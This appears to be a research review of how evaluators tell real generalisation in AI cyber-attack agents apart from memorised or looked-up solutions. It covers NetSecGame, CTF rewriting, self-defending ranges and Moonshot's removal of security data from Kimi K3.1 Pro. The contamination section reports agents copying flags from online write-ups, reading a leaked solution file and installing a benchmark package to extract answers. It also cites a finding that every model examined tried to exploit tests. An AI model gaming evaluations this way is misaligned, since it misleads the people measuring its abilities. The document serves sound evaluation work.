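In *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, Ondřej, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested the smallest kind of change. They made six versions of one network in NetSecGame, a free simulator of attacks on a company network. The versions differed only in their IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines and subnetworks. The agents that needed training in the game trained on five versions, and the researchers tested all the agents on the sixth.

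The network had five client machines, five servers and one outside machine on the internet. An agent started on a random client and had 100 steps to reach the servers, take over the one holding valuable data and send the data to the outside machine. It could scan a network, look for services, look for data, exploit a service or copy data out. Exploiting a service is a single action, so the study tests planning, not the technical work of an attack.

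The agents came from three families. Conventional value-learning agents estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring and choose the action with the highest estimate. Others were built to cope with change, either by replacing addresses with descriptions or by practising briefly on the new network. The rest used a language model, gpt-oss-120b.

| Agent | How it worked | Win rate on the sixth version |
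|---|---|---|
| Random | Picked any valid action | 6.0% |
| DQN, two variants | Value learning from 12 numerical features | 2.1% and 3.1% |
| DDQN | Value learning from a text encoding of the network's state | 0% |
| Conceptual Q-learning | Value learning with descriptions in place of addresses | 65.5% |
| MAML | Meta-learning, with practice on the test network | 40.0% |
| Reptile | A simpler form of meta-learning, also with practice | 2.8% |
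| ReAct | A prompted language model | 95.1% |
| LLM-BERT | A prompted language model, with smaller trained models choosing the action | 51.6% |

The conventional agents did worse than random choice, and Ondřej and colleagues conclude that even "cosmetic" renaming can break agents that implicitly memorise addresses. The evidence for this is mixed. DDQN fits the explanation best, because its encoder placed identical situations far apart when their addresses differed. But the paper reports DDQN's success rate on the training versions as 100 per cent in one place and zero in another, so the size of the drop is unknown.

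The explanation fits DQN less well, because its 12 features contained no addresses, only things like how many services a machine ran and whether the agent already controlled it. When DQN was trained and tested on a single network, its two variants won 25 and 35 per cent of the time. But after training on five versions, the simpler variant also did worse than random choice on one of those five, so its failure on the sixth can't be due only to new addresses. The cause may be the training on several versions in turn, or the switch from partly random exploration to always taking the action with the highest estimated value.

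Abstraction helped considerably. The conceptual agent represented each machine by a description such as "a controlled host with this service open", learned what to do with machines of that description, and translated its choice back into a real address. It won about two-thirds of its attempts on the sixth version, but had reached a 95 per cent win rate in four of five training runs, so the transfer was only partial. Translating back may account for some of the loss, since several machines can match one description and the agent usually chose among them at random. Abstraction alone may not explain its lead, because the agent also had hand-written rules that removed pointless actions, such as repeating one it had already tried, and it trained for 331,000 episodes, against 5,000 for DQN.

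Meta-learning trains an agent on many related tasks to find a starting point from which it can adapt quickly. Before its test, the MAML agent played 150 practice episodes on the sixth version and updated itself from the results. It then won 40 per cent of the time, which is well above chance, but after that practice the network was no longer unseen in the usual sense. The Reptile agent had the same kind of practice and still won less often than the random agent.

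The ReAct agent, which alternates between reasoning and acting, won 250 of 263 attempts, taking about 28 steps per win. Twelve of its 13 losses came from loops in which it proposed invalid actions until it reached the error limit. The ±22-point spread that Ondřej and colleagues report with the win rate would appear in any series of wins and losses averaging 95 per cent, so it does not show the sensitivity to chance that they suggest. With 263 attempts, the uncertainty in the win rate itself is only about three points either way.

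### Why the language models' lead is not evidence for attack training

The researchers never trained the ReAct agent in NetSecGame, so for this agent the sixth version was no more held out than the other five. They prompted the model with the rules, a description of the current state, examples of valid actions and a record of its last ten moves. Its high score shows what a general model can do with a suitable prompt, but not whether training on simulated attacks produces skills that transfer. If anything, the score makes it harder for a vendor to show that such training helps, because an attack-trained model could beat the prompted one by at most five points on this test.

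The ReAct agent's win rate also varied substantially across the five training versions, although they differed only in their addresses and the agent had trained on none of them. Its score on one version therefore does not reliably predict its score on another, so a sound test needs several new sets of addresses.

LLM-BERT is a closer test of the question because parts of it were trained. The language model wrote an analysis of the situation, and smaller models then chose the action and filled in its details. Ondřej and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller models on the ReAct agent's recorded moves in the five training versions. LLM-BERT won 52.2 per cent of its attempts on one of those versions and 51.6 per cent on the sixth, which had new addresses. Its win rate hardly changed, but a typical win took 29 steps with the new addresses, compared with 13 with the familiar ones. The result also concerns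 imitation, since LLM-BERT learned from another agent's moves and received no reward of its own.

The survey *Forewarned is Forearmed* (2025) describes Hackphyr, a seven-billion-parameter language model that Rigaki and colleagues fine-tuned for network attacks and that matched the much larger GPT-4. Running such a model and its base model on several sets of new addresses would answer the question that the NetSecGame study leaves open.

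*Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies* (2026) suggests that training can help models handle changing networks, at least in defence. It fine-tuned language models on the answers of an exact solver to place honeypots (decoy machines) as a network changed. The paper reports that the models learned "which topology changes actually matter strategically". This skill was taught directly, but the result shows that fine-tuning doesn't have to tie a model to one fixed layout.

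### Rewriting the program without changing the solution

*Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) presents Evolve-CTF, a tool that turns one CTF challenge into a family of 24 versions by rewriting its Python code without changing the code's behaviour. The tool then runs a known solution to confirm that each new version is still solvable. The study used 16 challenges from Cybench and InterCode-CTF, chosen because current models could already solve them. It tested nine models, four of them at two levels of reasoning, for 13 configurations in total. Each configuration made five attempts at every version, with a limit of 200,000 tokens per attempt.

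| Change to the program | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 98.0% |
| New names for all variables, functions and classes | 97.3% |
| Irrelevant comments added | 97.0% |
| Redundant conditions added | 95.1% |
| Unused functions added | 94.3% |
| Loops that never run added | 88.5% |
| All four kinds of addition combined | 64.0% |
| New names and all four additions | 55.7% |
| Obfuscation by a separate tool | 28.4% |

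Renaming alone made almost no difference. Combining the four kinds of addition lowered the success rate to 64 per cent, far below the roughly 82 per cent expected if their effects were independent. Evolve-CTF limited each kind of addition to keep the total size similar, so the combined version wasn't simply longer. Renaming seemed to matter more in cluttered programs, where it lowered the success rate by another eight points, although the uncertainty ranges for those two scores overlap.

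The obfuscation tool renamed everything, encrypted the text in the program and compressed the code. The 28.4 per cent success rate overstates how well the models coped with this. Three of the 16 challenges only required running the supplied program, which obfuscation does not affect, and nearly every model solved every version of them. On the other 13, the success rate under obfuscation was roughly 12 per cent.

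These drops mostly reflect the token limit. Of the failed attempts, 97.9 per cent ended because the model had used up its tokens, and 1.1 per cent because it had submitted too many wrong flags. With the four additions combined, the models made 8,776 tool calls, compared with 4,440 on the original programs, and relied much more on text searches to find the relevant lines. Some of the failed attempts might have succeeded with a larger token budget, so the scores don't show where the models stopped understanding the code.

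### Robustness to renaming does not rule out recall

Evolve-CTF keeps the method of attack fixed by design, so the 97.3 per cent doesn't prove that the models reasoned their way to the solutions. In one of the Cybench challenges, the program encrypts a message by shifting each letter by its position in the text, and the solver has to shift the letters back. A model that remembers this method from a published write-up can apply it whatever the variables are called, so renaming them tests only whether the model depends on familiar names.

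The flags don't change either, since the obfuscated programs behave exactly like the originals. A model that had memorised the flags could therefore have submitted them without reading any code, and the low success rate suggests that this rarely happened. Models could still have remembered a method, because a model that knows what to do may be unable to extract the values it needs from an unreadable program.

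To test for a remembered method, the evaluator must keep the program's familiar appearance but change the solution. The cipher program could keep its names, story and most of its code, but shift each letter by twice its position. A model that reads the program will notice the change, but applying the remembered method will produce nonsense. Honarvar and colleagues contrast their approach with Turbulence, an earlier benchmark for ordinary coding that sets groups of similar problems with different solutions. A model that passes both this test and the renaming test is probably working from the program in front of it, but if it passes only the renaming test, it may well be applying a remembered method.

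Like the NetSecGame study, this one did not compare any model before and after attack training. Evolve-CTF would suit that comparison because it can produce many altered versions of the exercises a model trained on.

### Targets where most services are safe

Most altered exercises still present a single program or service that the agent knows to be vulnerable. Luo and colleagues made the agent find the vulnerable service among safe ones. They took 30 known vulnerabilities in open-source software and built ten servers around each. Half of the 300 servers ran one safe service beside the vulnerable one, and the other half ran three. The agent received only the server's address, a short statement of its goal and some general tools, with a limit of 40 minutes or 40 steps. They counted a server as broken into if the agent succeeded in any of three attempts.

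The 19 models succeeded on 10.7 to 69.3 per cent of the servers. Adding safe services made little difference. The average success rate was 38.9 per cent on the simpler servers and 36.2 per cent on the busier ones, a relative difference that Luo and colleagues give as about 7.3 per cent. Agents more often kept attacking a safe service on the busier servers, but most failures had other causes. The researchers attributed 42 per cent of failures to poor use of the tools and 46 per cent to tools that couldn't identify the service or had no suitable attack.

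So a modest amount of clutter doesn't seem to stop current models, at least when exactly one service is vulnerable. But as in a CTF challenge, there was always a weakness to find. A more realistic test would include servers with no known weakness and record whether the agent gives up, wastes its budget or reports a break-in that didn't happen. The 300 servers also contain only 30 different vulnerabilities, so a model that knows one of them well can succeed on ten servers. Despite "emergence" in its title, the study compares general models with each other and doesn't test what attack training adds.

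### Ranges that defend themselves

On most practice networks, nothing happens unless the attacker acts. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, added a second agent that hardened the machines, watched for intrusions and responded to them. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked the same networks with and without this defender. The defender had administrative access and, on the two commercial networks, a 30-minute head start. The researchers work for companies that sell security models and practice networks, and they ran most conditions only once or twice.

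| Network | Without a defender | With Opus 4.6 defending |
|---|---|---|
| Small company, 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | 0 of 6 |
| Larger company, 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | 0 of 30 |
| Commercial enterprise range | 11 machines taken over | 6 |
| Commercial critical-infrastructure range | 16 machines taken over | 0 |

The results for the two company networks come from a defence that covered every machine. When a single defender protected one web server in the smaller network, the attacker got in through an identical server next to it and still captured four flags.

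The falls to zero are hard to interpret as a measure of the attacker's skill. On the 30-machine network, the defender's firewall rules made every server unreachable, so no attacker could have succeeded after that, and no ordinary user could have done any work.

On the commercial ranges, the defender's effect is hard to isolate. On the critical-infrastructure range, the undefended attacker took over 16 machines in about 48 hours over several sessions, while the defended session lasted less than seven hours. The attacker had taken over only three machines in its first undefended session, which lasted about four hours. When a smaller model defended the same range, it put its firewall rules on its own machine, where they protected nothing useful, and the attacker still made no progress. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute this to the protections the range already had. On the enterprise range,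 the attacker took over 6 and 11 machines in the two undefended sessions, although crashes disrupted the first. It took over 6 in the defended session, the same number as in one of the undefended sessions.

On the enterprise range, the defender changed the passwords, and the attacker recovered a new one from monitoring records that the defender had left poorly protected. The original network contained no such route, so the attacker can't have recalled it as a solution to that exercise. Evaluators could look for this kind of response in an attack-trained model. Opus 4.6 is a general model, however, and the study included no version of it from before any particular training.

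### Choosing the changes and reading a drop

An evaluator can turn these lessons into a fairly short procedure.

1. Name the behaviour under test and list the details it might depend on, such as addresses, names, layout or software versions. Change them one at a time and then together, since combined changes can hurt far more than single ones.
2. Build several versions of each change. Add a rebuilt copy of the original, to catch any differences that the rebuilding introduced by accident.
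3. Run a known solution on every version. If the target defends itself, check during the test as well that a route still exists and that legitimate users can still get in.
4. Remove labels that give the change away. In *CausalGame* (2026), a test of causal reasoning, an agent worked out that its environment would shift between stages from the name of the experiment, without using any data it had collected. The researchers then hid the name.
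5. Run the base model and the trained model on the original and altered versions, with the same scaffold and limits. Record why each failed attempt ended.

Researchers also need to test the base model on the altered target, because that target may simply be harder. The relevant measure is how much of the gain from training remains.

| Result on the altered targets | Most likely meaning | What to do next |
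|---|---|---|
| Both models drop by similar amounts | The change made the task harder for any agent. | Repeat the test with a larger budget. |
| Only the trained model drops | The gain depended on the detail that changed. | Restore that detail alone and see whether the gain returns. |
| Neither model drops | The skill doesn't depend on that detail, but the method may still be a recalled one. | Keep the appearance and change the solution. |
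| Both models drop to zero | The task may have become impossible. | Run the known solution again. |

Suppose the base model solves 20 per cent of the original targets and 18 per cent of the altered ones, while the trained model solves 60 and 25 per cent. The gain from training falls from 40 points to 7, so most of it depended on the original targets. With 100 independent runs for each of the four results, the standard error of that 33-point fall is about nine points, so chance is a poor explanation for it. If the trained model had instead solved 53 per cent of the altered targets, the gain would have fallen by only five points, and 100 runs per result would be too few to distinguish that from no fall.

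## Checking for memorised and looked-up solutions

A model that keeps its full performance gain on altered targets may still be using a method it has read, and an agent that finds the flag on the web doesn't need to attack the target. Evaluators therefore have to establish where a correct flag came from.

### Ways to get a flag without working it out

The model may have read the solution during training, and some published write-ups include the flag itself. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a review of automated penetration testing, describes an extreme case called soliloquising. The model writes both an action and its result in a single response, without interacting with the target, and the invented result contains a real flag from its training data.

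Attack training can add to what a model has memorised, since some developers train on public walkthroughs, as Kong and colleagues did for Pentest-R1. If a developer trains a model on the walkthrough of a machine and then tests it on that machine, all of the improvement may come from recall.

Knowing the method can be enough for a model to solve a challenge, even if it hasn't seen the flag. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* tested six models with write-ups from which the flags had been deleted. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate rose from 36.2 to 46.4 per cent, and the average number of challenges solved rose from 168 to 217 out of 658. Only 150 of the challenges had a matching write-up. If the whole gain came from those, the models solved about a third of them, on average, only because of the write-ups. A write-up for a similar challenge could also help,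 because many challenges reuse the same trick.

An agent with network access can also look up the answer during the test. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GPT-5 and o3 had done this on Cybench, in one case by searching an online write-up for text in the flag's format. Such lookups occurred in at least 0.3 per cent of CAISI's Cybench logs, according to Hamin and Edelman. CAISI distinguishes this from contamination of the training data, because an agent can look up the solution to a challenge that appeared after its training ended.

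Finally, the test may be faulty. CAISI discovered that it had left a Cybench solution in a configuration file that agents could read. Agents also sometimes score by exploiting the test, and AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined tried to do this. Such behaviour is unscripted, but it is not the skill a vendor is claiming.

Success on popular practice platforms is weak evidence of new skill because solutions are so widely available. In *Big Enough to Break Out*, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) tested an autonomous version of PentestGPT with Claude Opus 4.8 on three public practice machines, all of which have public walkthroughs. It succeeded in every scored trial. The researchers acknowledge that they could not tell reasoned steps from recalled ones using either their subtask checklists or their review of the transcripts. In three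 further runs, Claude Opus 5 failed to break into a machine still active on the practice platform Hack The Box. Recall would produce this contrast, but the active machine also required a much longer chain of steps, and the model and limits were different.

Recall can't explain every success on these platforms. Deng and colleagues entered PentestGPT v2, using Claude Opus 4.1, in a 2025 Hack The Box competition that had 13 new machines whose solutions were not yet public. It completed all eight machines rated easy or medium and two of the five harder ones.

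### Reused challenges against live competitions

In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) compared performance on old and new challenges more systematically. They ran three models in two existing scaffolds, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER. The 180 old challenges were from NYU CTF Bench, which reuses competition challenges from 2017 to 2023. The new challenges were from five competitions in July and August 2025, which the agents entered live. All the agents shared one team account, but a proxy hid their solves from one another and sent only the first correct flag for each challenge to the organisers. Each agent had three attempts per challenge, at up to about $3 each.

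| Model | Scaffold | Reused challenges | Live competitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | EnIGMA | 19.4% | 9.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | D-CIPHER | 14.4% | 5.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | EnIGMA | 12.2% | 5.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | D-CIPHER | 10.6% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | EnIGMA | 17.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | D-CIPHER | 12.8% | 5.7% |
| Average | | 14.4% | 6.3% |

Memorisation could explain the gap, since the models' training data ran to 2024 or early 2025 and many of the older challenges have public solutions. But the live challenges may have been harder, and Lee and colleagues say they can't cleanly separate the two explanations. Their only measure of difficulty is the weight that CTFtime, a site that tracks competitions, gives each event based on participation, placings and votes. The live events averaged 39.6, against 31.6 for the events behind the benchmark. Lee and colleagues consider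 these averages broadly comparable, but the difference favours the explanation that the live challenges were harder. The weights also apply to whole events, so they don't show how hard individual challenges are.

The gap remains even without SekaiCTF, a very hard competition with a weight of 55. Five of the six agents earned no rank in it, which suggests that they solved none of its 37 challenges. The published percentages imply that there were 176 live challenges in total, so leaving out SekaiCTF would raise the live average to at most 7.8 per cent, still little more than half the benchmark's 14.4 per cent.

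Other differences between the old and new challenges could also explain the gap in solve rates. Agents solved about 27 per cent of the benchmark's miscellaneous challenges but only 5 per cent of its forensics ones, so a different mix of categories would change the average. Organisers may also have set harder puzzles in 2025 than in 2017. A fairer comparison would match old and new challenges by category and by the share of human teams that solved them. If the gap remained, memory would be a more convincing explanation.

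Lee and colleagues also told the agent to use no "pre-trained knowledge or direct information about this assignment". With two of the models in D-CIPHER, this reduced the number of benchmark challenges solved from 49 to 35 out of 360. They suggest that the lost solves came largely from contamination. This is weak evidence, because an instruction can't erase what a model learned in training, and this one may have discouraged the model from using ordinary security knowledge. Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.13, though it ignores that both prompts were tested on the same challenges.

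The evidence on look-ups is much clearer. When the researchers gave D-CIPHER a web search tool, its success rate on the benchmark rose from 12.59 to 24.07 per cent, or from 68 to 130 solves across the three models. The logs contained 71 cases of cheating. In 63 the agent copied the flag from an outside source, and in 8 it followed a write-up. In one case, the agent installed the benchmark's own Python package and read the flag from it. The agents found this material online, although the survey by He and colleagues describes all 71 cases as flags retrieved from memory. The 71 cases could account for the entire gain of 62 solves, but some may be repeated attempts at the same challenge.

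The prompt strongly encouraged this behaviour. It required every plan to begin with a web search, and its example plan included researching "techniques and solutions". Lee and colleagues reply correctly that human competitors also begin by searching, but competitors in a live event cannot find a write-up of it. The experiment therefore shows how much look-ups can inflate a score. CAISI's 0.3 per cent is a better guide to how often agents did this without such a prompt, at least among the models of 2025.

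### Tracing each flag to its source

An average can't show which challenges an agent solved through its own work. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined each attempt individually. They ran three American models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT 5.5) and three Chinese models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.7 Max) in D-CIPHER. The 240 challenges came from four public collections, and each attempt could cost up to $3. Of the 1,435 attempts, 1,056 recovered a flag and 47 could not be evaluated.

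The CTF-ABACUS method first arranges the tool calls and their results chronologically. Language models then label each step with a specific technique and a phase, such as gathering information, analysing a weakness or exploiting it. Next, the method locates the first real exploitation of the target and the first appearance of the flag. The order and source of these events determine the classification. The counts of genuine solves and look-ups below are calculated from the published totals.

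| Where the flag first appeared | Classification | Flags |
|---|---|---|
| In the target's output, after the agent had exploited the target | Genuine solve | 770 |
| In the target's output, with no exploitation before it | Undemonstrated exploit | 151 |
| In an outside source | Looked up | 8 |
| Only in the model's reasoning | Decided by human reviewers | 127 |

The reviewers judged that the model had derived 115 of the last group by sound reasoning, for example by working out a cipher without running any code. They classed nine as recalled, one as guessed, one as leaked from the material given to the agent and one as unclear. Overall, 72.9 per cent of recovered flags followed an executed attack, 10.9 per cent were derived by reasoning and 16.2 per cent were supported by neither an executed attack nor sound reasoning.

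Most of the unsupported flags point to weak challenges rather than to memory. In the 151 undemonstrated cases, the target exposed the flag without the agent having to attack it, whereas recall and look-ups together account for only 17 flags. The unsupported share ranged from 8.6 per cent on CTFTiny to 31.0 per cent on Cybench. Counting only executed attacks lowered every model's score by 17.4 to 22.6 percentage points. (The paper gives these figures as percentages, but only percentage points fit its totals.)

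Removing a few bad challenges wouldn't eliminate shortcuts. Of the 196 challenges that at least one model solved, 40.3 per cent had both executed attacks and flags recovered in other ways, and only five exposed the flag to every model. Shortcuts are also hard to detect with simple checks. A keyword check on the command that produced the flag raised an alarm for 28.2 per cent of executed attacks and 29.0 per cent of unsupported flags, so it could not distinguish between them. Developers who keep every trajectory that ends in a correct flag will therefore also train their models on shortcuts.

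Two cases show how a broken test can lead a model to recall or look up the solution. In one, DeepSeek V4 Pro couldn't download the program it was supposed to analyse, but it called the challenge "well-known" and produced the correct flag from its reasoning. In the other, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the target website, so it found the organisers' public write-up and took the flag from there. As a simple control, an evaluator could run some attempts with the target switched off. Any correct flag would then have to come from memory, a look-up, a leak or a very lucky guess.

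The labels seem fairly reliable for what they measure. Security researchers rechecked a sample of 92 cases without seeing the original labels, and agreed with 93.5 per cent of the genuine solves and 86.7 per cent of the undemonstrated exploits. The second figure is based on at most 30 cases. If the researchers were right in every disagreement and the same error rates held across all cases, about 50 genuine solves would lose that label and 20 other flags would gain it. The share of executed attacks would fall from 72.9 to about 70 per cent. Milner and colleagues also report an average score of 98.3 out of 100 for how well the labels fit the trace, but the scores came from a model in the same family as the labeller, so they are weaker evidence than the human review.

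CTF-ABACUS traces the source of the flag but not the source of the idea for the attack. A solve can therefore count as genuine in this study even if the model remembered a write-up, carried out the same attack and read the flag from the target. The 72.9 per cent shows that agents usually perform an attack, but not that they worked it out themselves. The nine recalled flags are also weak evidence of how often models recalled a method.

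### The checks in order

The easiest check is to compare dates. If a task became public after the model's training data ended, the model can't have learned the published solution in training. For an attack-trained model, the relevant cut-off is the date of the newest material in either the original training or the attack training. Penligent gave neither date in its July 2025 post. When a benchmark contains tasks from before and after the cut-off, evaluators can also compare success rates on the two groups. *CyberGym* (2025) did this for agents that reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software, and *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) did it for agents that must find, trigger and repair a vulnerability.

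| Study | Model | Before cut-off | After cut-off | Fisher's p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CyberGym* | GPT-4.1 | 9.7% | 5.6% | 0.13 |
| Shi and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5, $10 limit | 19.4% | 18.8% | 1.00 |
| Shi and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5, no cost limit | 34.2% | 34.8% | 0.89 |
| Shi and colleagues | GPT-5.2, $10 limit | 21.7% | 13.0% | 0.19 |

*PentestEval* (2025) also found no consistent advantage for vulnerabilities that became public before the cut-off. These results are evidence against the view that memory explains most success on security benchmarks, but they can't rule out a moderate effect, because few tasks fall after the cut-off. For GPT-4.1, which succeeded on 8 of 142 later tasks, the 95 per cent interval for the advantage on older tasks runs from about −1 to +7 percentage points. For GPT-5.2, the p-values imply a standard error of about six points, so an advantage of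 15 points would be compatible with the data. The results may not apply to CTF challenges. *CyberGym* argues that the reasoning needed for its tasks isn't publicly available, whereas a CTF write-up usually sets it out step by step. Comparing tasks by date also can't detect look-ups during the test or old methods that work on new tasks.

Next, the evaluator can restrict network access. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the centre now runs coding tests offline, while its security tests allow package installation and access to a list of approved sites. A complete block would also stop legitimate research, such as reading a tool's documentation, so the test could understate the agent's abilities. It would not stop the model from recalling memorised solutions or finding answers left in the test environment. Package installation can also leak answers.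 D-CIPHER used it to obtain the benchmark's answers in Lee and colleagues' experiment, so evaluators should approve packages individually.

Fresh private tasks have no published solution for a model to recall or look up. The model can still apply a familiar method, however, and a low score may only mean that the tasks are hard, so the base model needs to attempt them as well. Good tasks are expensive to make, which tends to keep samples small. Deng and colleagues' 10 successes on 13 machines, for example, are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 46 to 95 per cent. Live competitions supply fresh tasks more cheaply, but only until the solutions appear.

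When evaluators have to reuse public challenges, they can generate a new flag for each run, as the CTF-Dojo researchers did where the challenge allowed it. An agent that submits the old published flag has recalled it or looked it up, so evaluators should log wrong submissions too. Random flags don't reveal whether an agent recalled the method, and neither do the rewritten programs of Honarvar and colleagues. The results from the models given write-ups without flags show how much such a method can help.

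The last and most laborious check is whether each decisive step follows from something the agent observed. Suppose the agent opens a hidden web page. If it had just read the page's address in a file on the server, the step has a visible reason. If the address is unusual and appeared in nothing the agent had read, recall is a serious possibility. Reviewers need the intended solution to judge this well. CAISI's automated reviewers raised many false alarms on CTF challenges, where flags can be hidden in many kinds of places, and became much more reliable once they had the official solutions.

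An agent may find a clue that points to its next step but already know that step from a walkthrough. It may also act without a clue and not be recalling a solution, since Normann and colleagues' models, when rewarded for speed, learned to try familiar attacks before inspecting targets they had never seen. To test a suspicious step, the evaluator can restore a copy of the environment saved just before the agent found the clue, then change which page the clue points to and make the target match. An agent that works from its observations should follow the new clue to the new page, so one that still requests the old page is probably recalling it.

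## What skill remains when attack material is left out of training

An agent can pass every check for recall and still have gained its skill from something other than attack training. Debugging programs, reading documentation and recovering from failed commands all help with breaking into computers, and general models practise them a great deal. A developer can measure what attack material adds by training the model again without it. If the retrained model still has a skill, the attack material was not its only source.

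A model may learn a lot from attack material even if leaving it out reduces the model's skill only slightly, because other training can supply the same skill. The invented success rates below illustrate this.

| | Without attack material | With attack material |
|---|---|---|
| Without further general training | 30% | 75% |
| With further general training | 80% | 90% |

Removing the attack material from the fully trained model's training lowers its score by only 10 points, but adding the material to a model without the general training raises the score by 45. A removal experiment therefore measures what the material adds to the model's other training. The same material could be much more useful to a vendor that starts from a weaker model.

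### Two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI published a comparison of this kind in October 2026, when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro. It planned to let anyone download the model, and according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), it did not want to release "open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as its later training grew. The company traced this to security tasks in the model's reinforcement learning and to security-related content in its mid-training data, the selected text used between original training and reinforcement learning. For the public release, it removed security-related data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

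Moonshot then tested the effect on its own benchmark of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The agent received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the agent had chosen, with the software's usual protections switched on. So the test measures the ability to exploit a known flaw more than the ability to find one. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives scores for the previous model, Kimi K3, and for a rival from DeepSeek.

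| Model | Tasks solved | Equivalent out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data removed (released) | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data kept | 90.5% | 19 |

On this measure, the version trained with the security data gained 57.2 points over K3. The released version, trained without that data, gained 47.7 points, or 83 per cent as much.

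That percentage depends on the scale. The removal also doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. If every task were equally hard and K3 also had three attempts, the three Kimi scores would correspond to single-attempt success rates of about 13, 43 and 54 per cent. On that scale, 72 per cent of the gain would have remained. The removal might have lowered the score more on harder tasks, because scores near the top of a test leave little room for a difference.

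The small number of tasks is a bigger problem. The last column of the table is calculated, not published, but if the scores are simple shares of tasks solved, the only totals below 200 that fit all four percentages are 21 and its multiples. With 21 tasks, the whole effect of the removal is a drop from 19 tasks solved to 17. Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.66 for that difference, and the 95 per cent interval for the loss runs from roughly −13 to +32 points. With 42 tasks, p would still be about 0.35.

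The data are therefore consistent with the removal having no effect, but also with it eliminating about half of the gain. The evidence for the released model's lead over K3 is much stronger (17 tasks against 7, p ≈ 0.004). The comparison supports the claim that a substantial gain survived, but not a precise estimate of 83 per cent.

The released model is still very capable, according to an independent test. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it matched a June 2026 Anthropic model on three new simulated networks, though neither model completed the hardest one. The test can't show how much skill the model lost when attack material was removed, because that would require testing the unreleased version.

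### Why the skill survived

The released model had almost certainly seen attack material. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a post-trained version of K3, meaning that the company trained the existing model further. Removing data from the later stages would leave intact whatever K3 had learned in its original training, which for a model of this kind presumably included a lot of published security writing.

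K3 was also already a competent attacker. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reported that the model kept track of an attack over long sessions, interpreted its tools' output correctly and recovered from failed approaches. CAISI reported that, on a simulated company network with a 32-step attack path, K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole path in one of ten attempts. The later training may therefore have made existing abilities more reliable, which is also the more cautious reading of the research on what RL adds. Moonshot's comparison doesn't show that a model could learn to hack without reading about hacking.

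The filter may also have missed relevant material in the later stages. A change to an ordinary program might be labelled only as correcting a length check, with no mention of security. A filter for discussions of attacks would keep it, but a model trained on thousands of such corrections learns where programs tend to go wrong. Removing these examples too would remove some of the knowledge any programmer needs. Because "attack material" has no clear definition, a developer that reports removing it should say how it decided what to remove.

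To test whether attack material left in the training data still contributes to the skill, a developer could train versions with half, 90 per cent and 99 per cent of the identified material removed. If the score kept falling with each step, the remaining material would probably matter too. If it levelled off early, the surviving skill would more likely come from other training.

General coding ability is the most obvious other source of attack skill. Franzen (2026) compares the two generations in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, using results from Artificial Analysis, an independent model-testing company.

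| Test | Kimi K3 | Released K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, coding work at a command line | 13% | 67% |
| CyberGym-E2E-AA, software vulnerabilities | 58% | 95% |
| Cyber Index, combined security score | 41% | 64% |
| AutomationBench-AA, tasks in business software | 58% | 73% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, difficult academic questions | 47% | 52% |
| SciCode, scientific programming | 59% | 61% |
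| CritPt, physics problems | 23% | 25% |

Scores rose most on a coding test. They also rose on the security tests but hardly changed on academic questions. We would expect this if the later training had mainly taught the model to work through long tasks with tools by trying something, reading the result and revising, much as an agent does when writing an exploit.

The pattern isn't entirely consistent, though. On Moonshot's own benchmark of long coding tasks, the score rose only from 55.95 to 61.2 per cent. The results also come from just two models, so we can see that coding and security scores rose together, but not whether one caused the other.

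The two generations also differ in other ways. Moonshot AI says K3.1 Pro received much more post-training computation, with RL across hundreds of kinds of task. Maier notes that the company gave no details of its training data, computation or changes to the model's design, so outsiders cannot tell which of these produced the 47.7-point difference. Comparing the two versions of K3.1 Pro avoids the differences between generations. Even then, the effect of removing the data could depend on whether the company replaced it with other material or trained the model on less.

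### What a developer's account can establish

Anthropic reportedly did not train Claude Mythos Preview on security tasks at all. It attributes the model's security skill to general training, which is a stronger claim than Moonshot's that general training accounts for the skill left after attack material is removed.

Outside evidence supports the claim that the ability rose sharply. AISI counts the gains made by Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026 among the largest it has seen on long attack tasks. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

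However, the size of a jump is weak evidence about its cause, because either general training or a large set of security exercises could have produced it. Two companies' models improved at about the same time, which is consistent with general progress, but both companies could also have added security material in that period.

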